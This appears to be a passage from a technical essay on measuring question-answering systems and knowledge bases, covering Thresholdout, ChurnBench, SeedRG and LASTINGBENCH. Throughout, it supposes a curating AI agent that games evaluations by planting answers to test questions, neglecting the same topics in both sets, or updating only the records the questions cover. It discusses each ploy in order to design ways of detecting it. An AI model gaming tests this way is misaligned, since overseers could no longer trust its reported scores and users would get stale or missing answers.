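The constants in the proof are so large that 1,000 versions, a budget of ten, a ten-point margin and 95% confidence would require about 17 million questions. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's values for direct use, and their own experiment used 10,000 examples in each set. The labels were random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When a simulated analyst used an ordinary hidden set both to choose variables and to test the result, the reported accuracy was over 63%. Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 variables contained useful information, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

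Thresholdout suits an analyst who seldom overfits. A curating agent that plants answers to the working questions would use up the budget quickly. If its working score is 90% and its hidden score is 66%, the gap exceeds the threshold for every new version, so a budget of ten lasts for ten versions. Exceeding the threshold this often is a useful sign of planting. But an agent could keep the two scores close by neglecting the same topics in both sets, and Thresholdout would not detect this.

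For most companies, fresh questions are probably a better choice than either method. If accuracy is 60%, a random sample of about 370 questions measures it to within five points either way, provided the company uses the sample for one comparison and then retires it. The retired questions can become working questions for the agent. The limit is the supply of expert answers, since a company with 100,000 user questions a month has plenty of questions.

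### Question sets that age

The correct answer to a question can change while the test stays the same. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tests for this with a simulated company that manages software licences. A ledger records each change of user, price or contract with its date, and a program calculates the correct answers from the ledger. The program counts a wrong answer as a freshness error if it was right when the system last refreshed its data, and as a reasoning error if it was already wrong then.

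The test has 180 questions and costs about $0.50 to $1.50 per run. Switching off scheduled updates raised the number of freshness errors from 4 to 45 when the data had 28 days to change, but made no difference when it had only one day.

This exposes neglect and prevents the test from rewarding an outdated answer. An agent could still pass the test by updating only the kinds of record that the questions cover. The method requires a dated record of every change, which companies often have for licences and prices but less often for advice written in prose.

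Public question sets also become less useful over time because language models learn the answers during training. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions that normally require facts from several documents, without giving them the documents. They report that the models answered 31% to 78% of the questions correctly, although their detailed results include one case of 82%. Some of the highest figures come from a multiple-choice set, where guessing helps.

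If the model can answer a question from memory, that question can't show whether an agent has deleted or neglected the page with the answer. Questions about a company's private rules mostly avoid this problem, but public help articles may well be in the model's training data. The easiest remedy is to run the questions without the knowledge base and, when testing the documents, leave out those the model still answers correctly. These questions should stay in the estimate of usefulness, because users ask them too.

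Liu and colleagues developed SeedRG to replace such questions. It maps the chain of facts behind a question, then swaps the people, places and organisations in the question, answer and documents for invented ones. It checks that the chain is unchanged and rejects the new question if a model answers it correctly without documents in any of three attempts. On HotpotQA, GPT-5's accuracy without documents fell from 50.0% to 1.4%.

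On SeedRG's new questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell even when it received the correct documents, from 83.8% to 43.2%. Memory may have been helping even with the documents present, but the new questions may also be harder or less clear, despite the check on their structure. The tests had only 70 to 100 questions per set. A company could use SeedRG to reveal neglect that the model's memory had hidden, but not to expose planting, because renaming a product throughout the knowledge base also renames it on the planted page.

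*LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the questions but changes the facts in the passages that support their answers. It first looks for signs that a model is answering from memory, such as a correct answer without any documents. A reasoning model then helps find the supporting passages, and the system rewrites them to support a different answer. The revisions affected 61% to 81% of the questions in four sets. GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 45%, although some models improved on other sets.

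This method makes the evidence false, so a model that sensibly distrusts an absurd document loses marks. The rewriting also needs a strong model and a lot of computation. Choosing the version that most contradicts the model's knowledge may not be worth the extra effort, since random alternative answers already brought GPT-4o down to 49%.

The idea could be more useful to a company as a test for planted answers and forgotten copies. In a disposable copy of the knowledge base, someone changes "60 days" to "75 days" in the official article and asks the question again. If the system still answers 60, the answer is probably coming from another page. That page may be a legitimate FAQ entry, but it will be wrong after the next policy change. An agent could pass this test by planting the answer in the official article itself, where the edit would overwrite it. Customers on the free plan would still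 not learn about their 30-day limit.
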